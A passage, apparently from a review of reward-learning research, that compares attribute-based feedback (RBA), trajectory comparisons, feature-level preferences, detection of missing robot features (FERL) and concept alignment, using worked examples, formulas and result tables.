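The bars stand for straight-line distance. If the target is ⟨15, −10⟩, a clip with scores ⟨12, −6⟩ is 5 away and a clip with scores ⟨3, −5⟩ is 13 away, so the program prefers the first. After training on many targets, a single network represents a different reward for each combination of softness and step size.

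RBA-Global uses binary search to find the user's target. For each attribute, it keeps a lower and an upper limit, starting at the lowest and highest scores in the recordings, and shows her the behaviour halfway between them. Suppose softness and step size both run from −20 to 20, and she would be happy with a softness of 14 and a step size of −9, give or take 2. She never sees these numbers.

| Softness and step size shown | Her answer | Softness range left | Step-size range left |
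|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Softer, with smaller steps | 0 to 20 | −20 to 0 |
| 10, −10 | Softer; the steps are fine | 10 to 20 | stays at −10 |
| 15, −10 | Good | done | done |

Guan and colleagues argue that this combines the advantages of both approaches. The user sets the explicit part of her preference, and the network supplies the tacit part, such as what makes a gait natural. However, the naturalness comes from the recordings. The reward function is trained only on comparisons between recorded clips, so if all of them look natural, training doesn't teach it to give an unnatural gait a lower reward. The agent therefore has to keep its movements close to the recorded ones, for instance by building on motor skills learned from the same recordings.

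### RBA-Local: a small change to the last clip

RBA-Global needs a target for every attribute at once, so the builders must fix the list of attributes before training. RBA-Local avoids this because it does not use scores. Its reward function, r(s, α, h, c), takes a state s, one attribute α, a direction h ("more" or "less"), and the clip c that the user has just watched. It should give the highest total reward to a clip that shows slightly but noticeably more or less of α than c, as h specifies, and is otherwise the same.

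For training, the builders supply pairs of clips that differ in exactly this way. The program again uses the Bradley-Terry model to train the reward function to prefer each edited clip to randomly chosen ones, which typically differ from the original too much, too little or in the wrong way. In principle, builders could keep adding attributes to such a model without changing its design.

This flexibility makes the search slower. If softness has ten levels and each request moves the robot by one, the user may need nine requests to get from one end to the other. Training data is also harder to collect. RBA-Global can learn from any varied set of clips, but for RBA-Local the builders have to find pairs with one small difference, and people may disagree about how small a noticeable change is.

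### The experiment

Guan and colleagues tested both versions in four simulated domains:

- a two-legged walker, with step size and softness of movement;
- a robot arm that lifts objects, with speed and instability;
- a car that changes lanes, with sharpness of steering and distance to the following car;
- a snake, with width of bend, compression and speed.

The experiments used 20 randomly drawn target behaviours per domain, none of which appeared in the recordings. A simulated user answered the questions. A trial succeeded if, within 500 answers, the agent reached roughly the target's level on each attribute, on a scale of five to ten levels.

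Guan and colleagues compared RBA with learning from trajectory comparisons, which they took care to make a strong competitor. The comparison method collected a large set of clips from the policies behind the recordings and showed whichever clip scored highest under its current reward model, so it did not have to train a new policy after every answer. This also avoided the problem Tien and colleagues had found, in which training drives an agent into situations that no recording covers. Guan and colleagues tried several ways of choosing questions and reported the best result.

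Each cell gives the share of targets reached and the average number of answers when the method succeeded.

| Domain | RBA-Global | RBA-Local | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 100%, 3.8 | 95%, 5.5 | 100%, 84.6 |
| Robot arm | 100%, 2.8 | 70%, 12.2 | 60%, 159.5 |
| Lane change | 95%, 4.0 | 70%, 7.1 | 100%, 162.3 |
| Snake | 85%, 4.2 | 55%, 6.5 | 5%, no average |

RBA-Global needed about 1/23 as many answers as learning from trajectory comparisons did in the walker domain, and about 1/40 as many in lane changing. In another variant, the user names the attribute in a phrase instead of picking it from a list, and a language encoder turns the phrase into numbers. With that variant included, RBA-Global's averages range from 2.5 to 6.4 answers.

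The averages leave out failed trials, which makes comparisons look better than they were, especially in the robot-arm domain. If each failure there counts as 500 answers, the average rises from 160 to 296. The number of answers needed also varied widely between targets. In lane changing, the standard deviation for comparisons was 184, larger than the average. In the snake domain, comparisons reached one of 20 targets, perhaps because the snake is the only agent with three attributes to get right at once.

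In lane changing, though, comparisons reached all 20 targets and RBA-Global missed one. When RBA-Global fails, further requests may not help. In one walker trial, the user kept asking for longer steps, but the robot's steps did not get longer when the target score rose from 18.51 to 18.62. The binary search got stuck because it relied on the robot responding to the change in score. RBA-Local sometimes failed by repeating the same behaviour, for example when the user asked a robot taking large steps to walk more softly.

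Both versions failed more often near the ends of the scale, such as very soft or very reckless movement. Guan and colleagues traced RBA-Global's failures to the reward function. The attribute scores still tracked the measured quantities at the extremes, but the reward for an extreme target did not produce the behaviour. This matters in practice because a person with a sleeping baby may well want the softest gait the robot can manage.

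The researchers also repeated the experiment with five to ten times as many levels per attribute. RBA-Global reached 55 to 80 per cent of the targets and needed about seven or eight answers when it succeeded. Trajectory comparisons reached 5 to 35 per cent and averaged 81 to 288 answers in the domains where an average was available. If each answer halves the remaining range, the added levels should require two or three extra answers, and RBA-Global needed about three or four extra.

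No people took part in these experiments. In the walker domain, the researchers measured softness by the robot's moving speed and the landing speed of its feet. They used this measure both to create the recordings and to simulate the user's answers, so the answer counts for RBA apply to a case where the builder and the user agree perfectly on what "soft" means.

### Where the saving comes from

An answer of "more" or "less" is useful because it halves the remaining range on an axis the program already knows. Three answers can distinguish eight levels and four can distinguish sixteen, so ten levels need three or four. Each answer carries at most one bit, the same as a choice between two clips, so any extra information in words explains only a small part of these results.

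Two attributes with ten levels each make 100 combinations, and seven perfectly chosen comparisons could also identify one of them. In the walker domain, the comparison method needed 85. It started with a neural network that could have rewarded any property of the movement, so it needed most of the user's answers to learn that softness and step size mattered. RBA had learned this from the builders' labels before the user gave any feedback.

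Her choice of which attribute to mention can give some extra information, because it indicates what bothers her most. Guan and colleagues also define a piece of feedback so that it can contain a request for each attribute, as in "softer, with smaller steps", so one answer may halve two ranges at once. This extra information helps, but it can't account for a factor of twenty or more.

The test of attribute feedback against trajectory comparisons would be fairer if both methods could use the attribute scores. Guan and colleagues gave the comparison method the recorded behaviour, but they describe no version that also used the scores.

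### Counting the builders' labels

To learn two attributes, RBA-Global needed about 200 labelled clips and RBA-Local about 200 pairs. If one label costs as much as one answer, the running totals for RBA-Global and comparisons are as follows:

| Users served | Walker, RBA-Global | Walker, comparisons | Lane change, RBA-Global | Lane change, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 85 | 204 | 162 |
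| 2 | 208 | 169 | 208 | 325 |
| 3 | 211 | 254 | 212 | 487 |

With three users in the walker domain, or two in lane changing, RBA-Global needs no more total feedback than comparisons, even counting the labels. A "user" here means one target behaviour, so the labels would already be worthwhile for a single owner who wants one gait for the day, another for the night and a third for icy pavements. For one person who sets the robot up once, comparisons take less feedback overall.

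But counting each label as equal to one answer understates the work of labelling, because the 200 labels include the order of the clips. Sorting 200 clips two at a time takes about 1,250 comparisons per attribute, even with an efficient procedure. With two attributes, that is 2,500 comparisons, which moves the break-even point to the 31st user for the walker and the 16th for lane changing. If the builder can instead score each clip on each attribute, labelling takes 400 judgements, and RBA-Global breaks even at the fifth user for the walker and the third for lane changing. The method can also learn from separate ranked pairs, so it may not need a complete order.

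Other differences favour RBA. Builders are paid for their time and do the labelling once, whereas a user has to answer questions when she would rather be using the robot. A company can also hand the labelling to contractors, because anyone who can see two gaits clearly can say which is softer, while only the user can say which she prefers.

The company could have a script produce the labels instead, as Guan and colleagues did, but scripted labels are probably a poor substitute for human ones when the attribute is something like how human a movement looks. *AlignDiff* (2023), a later system that also steers an agent by target attribute strengths, had one version trained on synthetic labels and another on human labels. People's judgements of the resulting behaviour agreed much better with the version trained on human labels.

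The recordings also take work to produce. Guan and colleagues made theirs by programming movements by hand, or by training agents with "sophisticated reward designs and hard-coded constraints", which meant writing reward functions, the task the method is meant to avoid. For driving and animated characters, they point to large public collections of recordings that could replace this step. The comparison method in their experiment used the same recordings, but Christiano and colleagues' original method did not need any.

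Guan and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to find the attributes without labels, using an autoencoder designed to separate the different ways in which sequences vary. It grouped similar-looking movements together but did not arrange them in any meaningful order. In a 2023 summary of the project, Guan named reducing the builders' labelling effort as a goal for future work.

### Tests with real people

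Two studies from 2024 had people try both direct adjustment and comparisons. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) let users type requests such as "move farther from the stove". The system represents clips and sentences as vectors in the same space. It adds the sentence's vector to the clip's to get an imagined, improved clip, and trains a reward model to prefer that clip to the one the user saw. The model also learns to prefer it to the clips that other sentences would have produced, assuming the user asked for the change they wanted most. If a robot has three adjustable properties and each can go up or down, the user's choice among six requests carries up to 2.6 bits of information.

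Ten people used the system with a real robot arm, which had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 typed requests and 20 comparisons, in separate sessions. In surveys afterwards, the language method scored 23.9 per cent higher on average. Participants also rated the behaviour it learned significantly higher over the course of the session. Each answer took 11.3 per cent less time, including typing, because participants had to watch only one clip.

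These gains are modest compared with those in Guan and colleagues' simulations. Because everyone gave 20 answers with each method, the study doesn't show how many answers the language method saves. The program chose clips at random for both methods, and choosing them more carefully might have improved the comparison method's results. Eight participants found comparisons convenient, and six found typing convenient. The language method also needed preparation, including 321 recorded trajectories and 496 sentences describing differences between them.

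*PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) comes closer to the missing test. Its system learns a map of driving styles from 24 demonstrations, of which people label only the eight most extreme. The map is a square in which the car's speed and its distance from other cars vary from corner to corner. A user clicks on a point, watches the car drive in that style, and clicks somewhere else if she isn't satisfied. The competing method shows her pairs of clips, chosen to be as informative as possible from a set of 176 styles. Unlike the comparison method in Guan and colleagues' experiment, it is given speed and distance from the start as the two things that vary.

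Ten people tried to match a randomly chosen style to within 15 km/h and 5 feet, in two traffic situations. They needed an average of 6.1 clicks or 7.2 comparisons, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ten other people, who first practised with each method for ten minutes, needed 2.1 clicks or 3.9 comparisons per style. This difference was significant, and nine of the ten preferred clicking. The figure for comparisons is probably too low, because the researchers stopped each attempt after ten answers and some people had not reached the target by then.

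People needed four to seven comparisons when the axes were known, whereas the simulated user in Guan and colleagues' experiment needed 85 to 162 without them. The tasks and tolerances differ, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is so large that most of RBA's saving very likely comes from knowing the axes. Adjusting attributes directly then saves perhaps half of the remaining answers.

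Participants' comments suggest why adjusting named attributes saves feedback. One said that the comparisons often offered a choice between raising both speed and distance and lowering both, "when I needed to tune them opposite of each other". Naming one attribute and leaving the rest alone avoids this problem. PECAN's users could not name attributes either, and several complained that the axes had no labels. To add them, the researchers would have needed to label the style of each demonstration, which is the kind of labeling RBA's builders have to do.

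Some comparison methods also make use of features. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) proposed asking users about features as well as clips. *CRED* (2026) asks only for comparisons but assumes the relevant features are known, such as how much of a robot arm's path passes over electronics. In its user study, people answered only six questions per task to teach the robot to avoid electronics or keep off asphalt roads. CRED recovered the intended reward more consistently than the other ways of choosing questions, and participants found it less mentally demanding. A user could therefore teach her robot to keep off the rug with a handful of comparisons, if someone has already given it a way to detect rugs.

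Comparisons have become somewhat more efficient even without named features. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents an interface for comparing groups of clips. After 21 minutes of feedback with each interface, group comparison produced better policies than pairwise comparison in seven of ten sessions, although the participants, all experts, found pairs easier to use. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) reports that comparing groups was 17.8 per cent more effective than comparing pairs when people gave the answers. These improvements still leave most of the gap that Guan and colleagues measured.

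People also differ in how they like to give feedback. Some of PECAN's users preferred to "just observe and then decide". Nemlekar and colleagues recommend comparisons for people who want to choose a style once and keep it, and direct adjustment for those who change it often, such as a passenger who wants a more aggressive car when she is running late. The more often the style changes, the sooner the feedback saved makes up for the work of labelling attributes, since each new style would otherwise need its own round of comparisons.

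## Can people's preferences be put into the concepts available?

A user of RBA can ask for a softer gait because the builders labelled softness. She may still not get the gait she wants, either because she can't say what bothers her about the current one or because she knows what bothers her but the system has no grounding for it. Better questions can help with the first problem, but the second requires a new concept.

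### How well people report their reasons

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two women's faces they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People reported only 13 per cent of these swaps, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 70 per cent of the swaps remained undetected even after the experiment, and that some people had justified their choice with features that only the swapped face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that psychologists found no significant difference between the wording of reasons for real and swapped choices, on measures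 such as certainty and specificity, so a designer could not easily identify the mistaken explanations from their wording.

Some preferences may also form during questioning. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people liked an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, though it notes that this finding is disputed. If choosing creates part of a preference, the user could not have stated that part beforehand.

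This evidence also raises doubts about trajectory comparisons. Someone who accepts the rejected face as her own choice may have had only a slight preference to begin with. If so, a reward model trained on her answer would learn from a nearly random choice. BIRD's two raters agreed only weakly about naturalness, even though they did not have to explain anything. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people detect some swaps without saying so.

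People describe their preferences more accurately when the options have distinct attributes. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weights people said they gave each attribute with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across its studies. Between a third and a half of participants described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as chance would predict. A group of decision scientists had expected people to know much less about their own weights.

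The two sets of findings are compatible if people can report on dimensions they already think of separately, such as price and size, but struggle to do so for a face, which they judge as a whole. Asking for a softer gait requires even less self-knowledge than these studies did, because the person names only one dimension and a direction.

### Comparing examples and naming what mattered

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, combine comparisons with named features. In their main task, a user teaches a program which mushrooms are good to eat. Each mushroom has six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), and each feature has three possible values. The user picks the better of two mushrooms, says which features mattered, and says which mushroom is better on a given feature.

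The program assumes that a mushroom's reward is a weighted sum of rewards for its features. It fits the weights by minimising a joint loss:

loss = (1 − m) × comparison loss + m × feature loss

The comparison loss is the usual cross-entropy for choices between whole examples. The feature loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to one feature at a time:

P(A's colour over B's) = exp(R_colour(A)) / (exp(R_colour(A)) + exp(R_colour(B)))

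The number m sets the balance between the two, and 0.5 worked best.

Suppose the current model scores mushroom A 2 points above mushroom B for smell and 1 point below it for colour. A's total is 1 point higher, so the model predicts with 73 per cent probability that the user will pick A. If she does, the comparison reveals little wrong with the model. But if she also says she prefers A's colour, which the model gave a probability of only 27 per cent, training has to correct how the model scores colour.

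The program also treats any feature she doesn't mention as irrelevant, so it creates new comparisons by swapping that feature's values between the two mushrooms and keeping her preference the same. If she prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy red one "because of the colour", the program adds a comparison in which a heavy green mushroom beats a light red one. When she mentions one feature out of six, there are 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five, so one answer can become up to 32 comparisons, or at most eight if she mentions three features.

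These extra comparisons teach the model to ignore weight. Let c be the advantage the model gives A for colour, and w the advantage it gives A for weight. The model fits the original answer better as c + w rises, and the swapped answer better as c − w rises. For any value of c, it fits the two answers together best when w is zero.

Peng and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated user who always named the right features. The method needed fewer examples to learn accurate rewards than learning from comparisons alone, and each of its two parts also helped on its own. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward, the case in which swapping produces the most new comparisons.

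The next experiment used descriptions that people had written for an earlier study of flight booking, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the combined method again learned faster than comparisons alone.

Thirty-six people recruited online, in three groups of 12, each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared every feature, and the third also described what mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate rewards, especially when few features counted. Its members did not take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, but the group that compared every feature did take longer. With 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate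 difference in effort.

The researchers gave participants reward functions and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the participants were not judging by their own tastes. The study shows that people can report the relevant parts of a rule they have been given, which is much easier than working out why they prefer one face to another.

### When silence misleads

The inference from silence fails if a user mentions only her main reason. Suppose she values green over red by 3 points, a pleasant smell over a neutral one by 2, and a light mushroom over a heavy one by 2. She prefers a green, pleasant, light mushroom to a red, neutral, heavy one, and mentions only the colour. The program swaps the other two features and assumes that she would still pick the green mushroom:

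| Features swapped | Green mushroom's true advantage | Is the assumed answer right? |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 3 − 2 + 2 = 3 | Yes |
| Weight | 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 | Yes |
| Both | 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 | No |

One of the three added comparisons is wrong. The two correct ones also do some harm because, together with the others, they push the values of smell and weight towards zero. The resulting model would rate a green mushroom that smells pleasant the same as one that doesn't, although this user would not.

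Peng and colleagues limit such errors by swapping only values that appear in the pair. If both mushrooms smell neutral, the program learns nothing false when the user doesn't mention smell. A version that tried every possible smell could wrongly teach the program that she doesn't mind a stinky mushroom.

The simulated user never left out a relevant feature, so that experiment could not reveal this problem. The people who described flights and mushrooms could leave features out, and the method still beat plain comparisons, which suggests that omissions did not cancel the benefit on average. Before treating unmentioned features as irrelevant, a program could also ask the user about a few of them.

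Sometimes no feature accounts for a person's preference. Peng and colleagues point out that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. Such a preference violates their method's assumption that preferences can be broken down into features.

### When a known concept stands in for a missing one

Even a user who can explain exactly what she wants needs the system to have the right concepts. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) argues that a robot's set of features should be rich enough to express whatever the person wants. If a feature is missing, a learning program usually carries on and fits the best combination of the features it has.

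Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, show how this goes wrong with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The robot's only adjustable concept is the cup's distance from the table. A person pushes the arm to turn the cup upright, and the robot updates its penalty for distance in the standard way:

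new penalty = old penalty − α × (distance after the push − distance before)

Here α is the size of the learning step. If the push happens to raise the cup a little, the penalty falls, and the robot plans to carry the cup higher. If a later push lowers the cup, the penalty rises again. In the researchers' example, the arm's path oscillated, although the person did not want to change its height.

A substitute concept can also work well enough to hide the gap. For example, a penalty on *has_broken_ladder* would hide it until the ladder agent had another reason to enter the storage area.

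### Noticing that no known concept fits

Bobu and colleagues detect gaps by measuring how well the known concepts explain what a person does. For a path that she demonstrates, they use the formula

P(path) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the path)

The cost is a weighted sum of the known features. A high β means people nearly always choose low-cost paths, and a β of zero means they choose at random. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the weights. If only low values of β fit the path, no weighting of the known features explains it well.

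In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm from a shelf to a table. The robot had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right feature with high confidence. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for every combination of its three features.

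But when people started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also stayed well away from the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence from one of these paths that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other people's paths did not avoid it, and the robot became less confident when it considered all 12 together.

The test can also raise a false alarm. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance along the whole path, so the ideal path dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually because that seemed more natural. As a result, a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt even though the robot had the right concept, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the preference clearly.

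A person correcting a moving robot may give it only one push. To estimate β quickly, Bobu and colleagues compare her push u with the smallest push u\* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, and λ is how much people are assumed to mind the effort. If she wants the cup closer to the table, she will probably push straight down, so u is close to u\* and β is high. If she pushes mostly sideways and lowers the cup only slightly, β is low. If ‖u\*‖² is 4, a push with ‖u‖² of 5 gives ten times the confidence of one with ‖u‖² of 14.

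The robot then learns less from pushes that it cannot explain. In a study with 12 people, this brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what was intended when the corrections concerned a feature it lacked, and made no significant difference when it had the right feature. But participants' ratings of whether the robot did the task as they wanted did not differ significantly between the methods. Ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it doesn't fix the problem the person was trying to correct, such as a tilted cup.

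Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, distinguish a missing feature from two other causes of low confidence. The person may have pushed clumsily, or the robot may have learned an existing feature badly and need more examples of it. They call it "feature confusion" when known features explain input that was about something else, as with the laptop. This becomes more likely as the robot's features can express more, because some combination of them will fit almost any single push. Gaps in a larger vocabulary are therefore harder to detect, although there are fewer of them.

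### Showing the robot what is missing

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, turn the low-confidence signal into a request for help. In their method, FERL, the person teaches the missing feature by moving the robot:

1. The person pushes the arm, and the robot estimates how well its known features explain the push.
2. If its confidence is too low, it asks for several "feature traces". To teach it to avoid a laptop, she starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in different directions.
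3. A neural network learns to give each state a value between 0 and 1 that falls along every trace. Training also encourages all the starting points to have the same value, and all the end points.
4. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, uses it to reinterpret the original push, and plans a new path.

Each trace contains many comparisons, because every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 741 ordered pairs. Ten traces give about 7,500 pairs, including those that match starting points and end points across traces. These pairs overlap a great deal, so they provide less information than 7,500 separate answers, but the person only has to move the arm ten times.

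With traces from an expert, FERL learned most of the six test features well and had the most difficulty with a penalty for passing between two objects. FERL also recovered the intended rewards more accurately than a method that learned from full demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more recorded states. Twelve other people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to untrained ones, and still led to better rewards than an expert's demonstrations did.

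All 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can identify which feature is missing when they correct a robot for their own reasons. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. A trace lets a person convey a feature without naming it, but she must still know where the feature is strong and where it is absent. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer version of this work, also uses traces to teach features one at a time before the person gives any demonstrations.

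A trace can be ambiguous in the same way as a push. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found that neither FERL nor any of their own models could learn from such traces that only the laptop mattered. So they let the person move the laptop while keeping the robot's path fixed. One of their models then learned roughly the right feature, two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and FERL could not connect the feature to the laptop.

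The successful model started with concepts that the researchers had specified by hand, labelling each object's type and whether it was open, fragile or hot. These labels also make it possible to express a preference such as avoiding the laptop only when the robot carries an open cup. FERL, which didn't have the labels, learned the same feature for open and closed cups. The researchers made all the traces themselves, so nobody knows yet whether users would find it natural to correct a robot by rearranging the table.

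### Choosing concepts from a long list

Designers could try to avoid gaps by starting with hundreds of candidate concepts. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) studies how to choose a small set from such a list for an agent that selects its actions using concepts alone. If two states have the same values for every chosen concept, the agent must treat them alike. This can lead it to choose worse actions unless each action is worth the same in both states.

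Their algorithm measures the difference between states s and s′ as

D(s, s′) = max over actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It then looks for concepts that separate the states with the largest differences. If ε is the largest difference left between any two states that the concepts cannot tell apart, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with the best policy. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is 200ε, so the guarantee is very loose.

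In practice, the algorithm did better than the bound suggests. When it chose a quarter of the available concepts and the agent recognised them perfectly, it beat three simpler selection methods in four of five environments. The improvement over the best of the three ranged from 5 per cent in the Atari game Boxing to 159 per cent in balancing a pole on a cart. For a standard set of bird photographs, researchers usually use 112 concepts that people selected from 312. The algorithm came within 0.6 per cent of the performance of those 112 concepts using only 80, but picking the concepts that varied most did equally well.

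This kind of selection can work against a user's preference. If a robot can do its task equally well from a spot on the rug and a spot beside it, D is zero, and the algorithm can drop "on the rug". The concept would matter only if the reward already included the user's wish to keep the robot off the rug. Raman and colleagues' algorithm also chooses only from a fixed list, so it cannot add a concept that nobody thought of.

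Their idea does suggest a way to use trajectory comparisons to look for gaps in the vocabulary. A program could show a user two trajectories that have the same values for every known concept. If she prefers the same one each time, no reward built from those concepts can explain her choices, and the vocabulary lacks something she cares about. If she can name the difference, she can teach it with labelled examples, as PRESCA's users do. Otherwise, she may still be able to show it with a trace.

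## Does the agent mean the same by a word as the user?

A user can teach the agent *in_storage_area* with hundreds of labels and still find it in the storage area. There are three possible reasons:

- The grounding is noisy. It follows the right property but sometimes gets it wrong, perhaps when the agent is at the edge of the green region.
- The grounding follows a different property that usually occurs together with the concept.
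- People apply the word differently, so a classifier that is right for one user is wrong for another.

More labels usually reduce noise but, like more comparisons of clips, they can't separate two properties that always occur together. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. More photographs of wolves in snow would not have corrected it, but some of wolves on grass might have. PRESCA could have a similar problem, because Soni and colleagues start their search for positive examples next to the broken ladder. If the storage area is large, the classifier could learn "near a broken ladder" and miss the far end of the area.

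People often mean different things by the same word. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected judgements of similarity and of features, and estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable meanings in the population. If ten meanings were equally common, two people chosen at random would share one only 10 per cent of the time. People also tend to believe, wrongly, that others share their meaning, so a user is unlikely to volunteer a definition.

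Many differences in what people mean by a word have no practical effect. One person may picture a sweet red apple and another a tart green one, but they can still talk about apples. *Avoiding Conflict* is also about speakers who coordinate without agreeing on their concepts. For an agent, a difference matters only if it changes the label of a state or trajectory that affects what the agent does. Users will rarely disagree about whether the agent is inside a marked green region, but they may well disagree about "safe", "soft" or "close to the door".

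### Learning one person's version of a word

Modak, Patton and colleagues, in *SYNAPSE*, describe a system that learns what one person means by a phrase such as "a good taxi drop-off location". One passenger may want to be near a door, while another wants shade. The user drives the robot to a spot she likes and explains her choice, for example by saying that it is on the pavement and far from the car. The system then works as follows:

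1. A language model picks out the objects (pavement, car) and the relations (on, far from) in her explanation.
2. Vision models find the objects in the camera image, so she doesn't have to teach them.
3. If a relation is new, the system asks her what it means and adds it to a library of concepts.
4. The language model writes a short program with gaps for the numbers, such as "good if on the pavement and more than __ metres from a car".
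5. A solver fills the gaps with the values that fit as many of her demonstrations as possible.

Suppose the user calls spots 3, 4 and 6 metres from a car good and a spot 2 metres away bad. Any threshold between 2 and 3 metres fits all four. She gives the form of the rule in words and uses demonstrations to convey the threshold, which she might find hard to state.

Modak and colleagues tested Synapse on three driving concepts, using images from a different part of their campus than the training images. The score is the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas as a percentage of their combined area, so 100 is a perfect match.

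| Concept | Synapse | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Good place for an emergency stop | 74.1 | 63.7 |
| Good place to drop off a passenger | 80.7 | 64.0 |
| Good place to park | 62.8 | 52.8 |

Synapse learned the emergency-stop concept from 29 demonstrations, whereas the competing neural networks had 224 labelled images. The paper's text gives the closest competitor's score for emergency stops as 57.4, but its table includes a competitor that scored 63.7.

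Asking the user what a word means also helped in another test. On the full set of emergency-stop images, Synapse scored 76, while a version that kept the library but did not ask the user about new relations scored 64. Both used GPT-4, and a newer language model might guess the meaning of "close" better, but the same guess cannot be right for two users who mean different distances.

Modak and colleagues also had ten people show how they like a dinner table to be set, because the driving tests don't compare users with each other. Each person gave one demonstration for each of five sets of objects, and Synapse learned a separate program for each person. When the participants rated one another's arrangements, each person's own program did best for that person. This is good evidence that one definition of "a good arrangement" would not suit everyone. However, the test doesn't separate differences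 in what people mean by "good" from differences in what they like.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first learn what each value means in a given setting and then how much weight each person gives it. Separating the two can save work. If two passengers agree on which routes are safe but only one is willing to arrive late, a program can use the same meaning of "safe" for both and change only the weights. If they disagree about which routes are safe, changing the weights may not be enough. The researchers tested their method in simulations of firefighting and route choice. In route choice, the values were correlated, which made it harder to learn how people weighed them.

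### When a person's choices rest on a different picture of the world

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) show in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that these problems also affect programs that learn from behaviour, even though the user doesn't need to say any words. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what a person does and infers the reward she is pursuing. Such programs normally assume that she understands the task correctly. If someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is stands in one, the program may conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle.

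The test environment is a grid with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks, each three squares wide and three high. Dark blue squares are walls, but light blue squares, called notches, are passages through the blocks. Some simulated walkers use the notches, while others treat every block as solid. Each walker crosses three grids. In the hardest case, a walker prefers the pink goal but doesn't notice the notches. This walker can reach the pink goal without a notch in only one grid, so it goes to the yellow goal in the other two.

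The standard method calculates the probability of each possible reward R, given the observed path ζ:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

It works out P(ζ | R) from the true rules of the grid. Rane and colleagues also infer T̃, the rules as the walker understands them, which they call her construal:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a walker who sees a way to both goals chooses her favourite 90 per cent of the time, and one who sees no way to the pink goal always goes to the yellow one. These are the probabilities of going to pink once and then to yellow twice:

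| Explanation | Probability of the three paths |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Prefers pink, doesn't notice them | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow, doesn't notice them | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard method uses only the first two rows and gives a 90 per cent probability that she prefers yellow. If all four explanations were equally likely beforehand, the joint method gives an 83 per cent probability that she prefers pink. In Rane and colleagues' simulations, the standard method also gave a high probability to the wrong answer in the hardest case, which the joint method got right. The two methods did about equally well when the walkers used the notches.

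Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse a program can do if it ignores construals. They take it from a 2021 paper by Viano and colleagues:

performance gap ≤ γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

Here γ is the discount factor and R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, for one step. D is the largest difference between the true probabilities of an action's outcomes and the probabilities the person assumes. The possible gap grows with each of these quantities.

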